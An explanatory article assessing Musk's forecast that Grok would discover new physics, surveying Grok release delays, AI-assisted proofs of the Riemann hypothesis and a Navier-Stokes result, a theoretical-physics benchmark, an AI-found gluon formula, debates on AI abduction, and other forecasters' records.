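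Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, and the company claimed it was as intelligent as Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Hall reported in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026). Musk sounded less confident on 14 September, when he put the next version, Grok 4.7, roughly level with Claude Opus 5.0 and said its handling of images and other media needed fixing. He thought Grok 4.9 might reach the level of Fable or OpenAI's Astra, IT之家 reported. This seems inconsistent with the August claim, unless he meant a newer Fable.

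Grok 4.8 has been slower to arrive. Musk had said it would finish training in mid-September, but on 10 November it had only just moved from pretraining, in which a model learns from a large amount of data, to reinforcement learning. He said its scores were improving but its current state did not impress him, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*. He blamed part of the delay on the software rewrite, which replaced standard tools with the company's own C and C++ code and, he later said, took six to eight months.

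That same day, a user on X asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5. Musk said no and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, the Chinese news site ifeng.com reported. He said Grok 5 should surpass it, perhaps in another two or three months. In early December, several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing and Grok 5 had not been released.

Grok 5 was once due in the first quarter of 2026. In November 2025, Musk told an investment conference that it would have 6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, twice as many as Grok 4's base model. By April 2026, the company was training one model of that size and another with 10 trillion parameters, but Musk did not say which would become Grok 5.

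A shortage of computing power does not seem to be the main problem. Anthropic also uses the company's Colossus II supercomputer, under agreements that cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to SpaceX filings cited by 凤凰网. Musk is in effect renting out capacity to Anthropic, even though he admits that Grok can't yet beat Anthropic's model.

If Grok 5 is released two or three months after 10 November, it will arrive in January or February 2027, after the technology deadline. It would then have about five or six months to discover new physics before 9 July. If the wait is twice as long, which is typical of Musk's late projects according to MuskOmeter, it would have only two to four months.

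## What other AI systems have discovered

Musk's expectations look much more accurate if any company's AI counts. In July 2023, he asked where the solution to the Riemann hypothesis was. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. AI has also produced new results in theoretical physics and a drug now in late-stage trials, but it has not yet found a new law of nature.

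### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. There are 25 below 100, and a formula estimates how many lie below any larger number. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the estimate is never off by much more than the square root of that number. There are about 37 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis allows an error of about a million in that estimate. Riemann's original proposal was about the zeta function, which equals zero at infinitely many points. He proposed that all of these zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line.

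In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, AI proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) noted that human experts had worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

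The full proof is based on an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there can be at most 100 solutions. The argument is hard to adapt to whole numbers because detecting repeated zeros involves differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

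*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge describes who did what. Alpöge set out to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered the search to the matching setting for whole numbers. There, he and Claude tried to imitate repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that, for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have the square root of X lifts, or a thousand lifts for numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that Claude made tens of such contributions and "far outpaced" him near the end.

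Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so his praise deserves some caution. But he also says he came up with the strategy himself, and a user without his training would be very unlikely to have done so. His timeline of the work starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so OpenAI's AI may deserve some credit too. By this account, Claude supplied enough of the proof to pass the attribution test, although it did not work alone.

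The proof's correctness is much less debatable. Alpöge released it as a 17-million-line library in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Because the code might have proved a slightly different statement, volunteers used two independent tools to compare its conclusion with a version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. They also ran several checkers written in different programming languages, in case the checking software had a bug. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independent checker checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

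People do not yet understand the proof. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it grew past 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof must be intelligible and give people insight, and that this one fails on both counts. That is a serious complaint about the purpose of mathematics, but Musk asked only for a solution, and this is one. The experts who worked through the October proof have also shown that AI's arguments can be made understandable.

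A judge who wanted to wait for the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize would have to wait until the proof had been published, at least two more years had passed and mathematicians had generally accepted it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

### A theorem about fluids

OpenAI had announced a solution to another of the Clay Institute's prize problems on 8 September. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the speed at some point in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can when a suitable smooth force pushes on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and finished in 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough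 claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). OpenAI also wrote out the full result in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted.

The theorem could count as new physics only on the loose reading, which includes proofs within known theory. It shows a limit of these equations, which engineers use to design aircraft, but it doesn't predict anything an experimenter could look for. No real fluid reaches infinite speed. The equations treat water as a continuous substance, but it is made of molecules, and a flow close to breakdown would no longer behave as the equations assume.

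The credit is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on related problems for about a year, using several AI models and building on earlier research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI started its own attempt on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company denies any ties to other research. Even if that is right, a rumour that a problem has been solved is useful information, much as it helped Grok 4.5 to know that the network-flow conjecture was false.

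### Fifty problems in theoretical physics

The best evidence of what AI can do in physics comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a test by Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues. It contains 50 research problems whose answers nobody had published. One is to calculate how fast axions, which are hypothetical particles, would turn into light inside a solid. Another is to find the size of the disturbances that form when a fluid flows over a flat plate. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while physicists from neighbouring specialties would need much longer.

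Five AI agents, not including Grok, each tried all 50 problems without hints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 for $116 in total, or about $2.37 per correct answer. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the best model with freely available weights solved 27. Astra still solved 46 without web access, which suggests that it had memorised much of the physics literature.

Kagan-Kans (2026) recounts in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that Astra at first seemed to have solved nearly 90% of the problems. The team then showed it the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra answered that the experts had made the mistakes. The experts checked, found subtle errors in their own work and ended up agreeing with Astra each time. The only problem it missed was something of a trick question.

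Those disputed problems are arguably the only ones in the set on which Astra discovered anything. For the others, a person had already worked out the right answer. Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. They chose such problems deliberately, advising contributors to publish anything important instead.

The team also discusses why agents this good at calculating have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Before there is anything to calculate, somebody has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into something a person or machine can compute. In the team's experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting. They are also poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first one proves too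 hard. The team could not measure either weakness and does not predict whether they will last.

Working theorists use AI mostly for calculation and checking. Edward Witten, the most cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. Juan Maldacena told Kagan-Kans that he uses AI to search the literature and do some calculations. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin contributed one of the wrong answers to the test. He now gives Astra one of his old papers a day, and it criticises almost all of them. OpenAI gives Karch his subscription for free, but his own error is a good reason to take him seriously.

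### A formula for gluons

AI had contributed to a new result in particle physics by February 2026. Gluons carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculate the probability of a particular collision outcome from a quantity called an amplitude. Each gluon has positive or negative helicity, which is roughly the direction of its spin relative to its motion. According to a textbook argument, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation when exactly one gluon has negative helicity.

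In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) found a gap in that argument, which relies on a mathematical choice that is impossible when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way called half-collinear. They calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, where the expression already has 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro then simplified their results, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. In the special case the formula covers, the core of the amplitude is always 1, −1 or 0.

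An internal version of GPT-5.2 reached the same formula and proved it after about 12 hours of reasoning, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026). The physicists then checked it with a standard method for building large amplitudes out of smaller ones.

OpenAI had an obvious reason to play up its model's part, but Anthropic, a competitor, has also described the work. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) agrees that the model found the formula and that the formula was new. It adds that people had the key insight about where to look, which goes back to earlier work by Witten and others. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, said he had long suspected computers could take over the search for simple formulas.

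This is new physics on the loose reading, and the AI contributed enough of it to count. It falls short of the middle reading because nobody can observe the effect. The special alignment requires complex-valued momenta or a "Klein space" with two time dimensions, and neither is available in a particle collider. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) still derives the textbook zero for generic momenta and mentions the half-collinear case as an exception. OpenAI later gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper as a guide and asked it for the matching amplitudes of gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity. This extended the result but did not make it any easier to test by experiment.

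### Deduction and the leap to new axioms

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that language models can't produce new physics in the strict sense. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from a sketch that Einstein drew in a letter. Einstein described discovery as a cycle in which a scientist experiences the world, leaps to a set of axioms, deduces their consequences and compares these with experience again.

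Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction is finding a rule that fits many observations, deduction is working out what follows from a rule, and abduction is inventing an explanation for something surprising. He grants that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but calls them "structurally incapable" of abduction.

Zahavy's main evidence is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Newton's theory fitted almost every measurement, and the only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein therefore had too little data for induction, and he couldn't deduce his axioms because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy believes Einstein reached them through thought experiments, which drew on a physical sense of how bodies move. An AI would need something similar, such as a model of the world it can run as a simulation.

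The results since January don't contradict this argument. The gluon formula is a pattern that fits several worked cases, which Zahavy would call induction. The Riemann proof took great invention, but it is entirely deduction, since Sutherland's records show that its main theorems rest on Lean's three standard axioms. But if deduction can include an idea as surprising as Claude's chain of lifts, being limited to deduction is less of a handicap than it seemed.

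"Structurally incapable" is also a stronger claim than one historical case can support. Einstein needed more than data to arrive at general relativity, but a model trained on text might still be able to invent a useful thought experiment, since physicists have been writing theirs down for centuries. A fairer test would be to train a model only on texts from before Einstein's work on gravity and see how close it gets to general relativity. In any case, Zahavy's argument matters mainly for the strict reading, because an AI could satisfy the middle reading by predicting a new effect from existing laws, without inventing any axioms.

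### Why physics and medicine take longer

Mathematicians can check a proof entirely with software. Volunteers took about a day to certify the Riemann proof, and an AI can use the same software to test thousands of partial arguments as it works. Physicists have to test a new theory by experiment, which may require a machine that does not exist yet. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but physicists did not detect it until 2012, after they had built the Large Hadron Collider, and better theoretical work would not have shortened that wait by much.

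An AI could make a discovery faster by finding an unexplained signal in data that a telescope or collider has already recorded, or by predicting an effect that a laboratory can test in weeks. Such a discovery is still possible before July 2027, but confirming a departure from established theory by then would take a lot of luck.

Medicine has the same problem, as the drug rentosertib shows. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule, and announced it as a drug candidate in early 2021. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is usually fatal. In a trial published in Nature Medicine in June 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could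 breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but only 18 patients took the highest dose.

Insilico announced that it had given the drug to the first patient in a larger Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, which would bring the total time from candidate to medicine to roughly nine years. At that pace, if Grok designed a drug this month, nobody could confirm that it worked until about 2035.

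Software is much quicker to test. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, had found a better way to assign jobs to the computers in Google's data centres. Google had been using the method for over a year, and it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. By that account, AI had invented a useful technology even on the strict reading before Musk made his forecast about Grok. His 2023 DealBook prediction also came true by its deadline, if inventing a technology was enough to fulfil it.

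### Other people's forecasts

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar forecast in June 2025, a month before the Grok 4 launch. He wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". The gluon formula arguably proved him right by February 2026. If it did, and "likely" means 75%, his Brier score is 0.06.

Altman's prediction was easier to fulfil. He did not say whose systems he meant, and an insight doesn't have to be useful or survive an experiment. AlphaEvolve had arguably produced such insights before he wrote. Musk named one company's model and said its inventions would be useful, so he deserves more credit than Altman if he is right. But he was also more confident than Altman, even though a harder claim called for less confidence.

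Forecasters made the opposite error about mathematics, expecting progress later than it came. A week before Alpöge's announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus gave 2035 as the date for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, down from the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz cautions that many users do not update their old forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Claude did worse, giving a 0.05% chance of a solution within a 40-day window. It called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated", and its forecast received a Brier score of 0.999, almost the worst possible.

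Traders then raised the odds that somebody would settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, before 2028. The odds went from 5% to more than 50% within a week, which Mowshowitz calls an overreaction. Raising the odds of new physics by as much would be an even bigger mistake, because a proof checker can't verify that a theory describes the real world.
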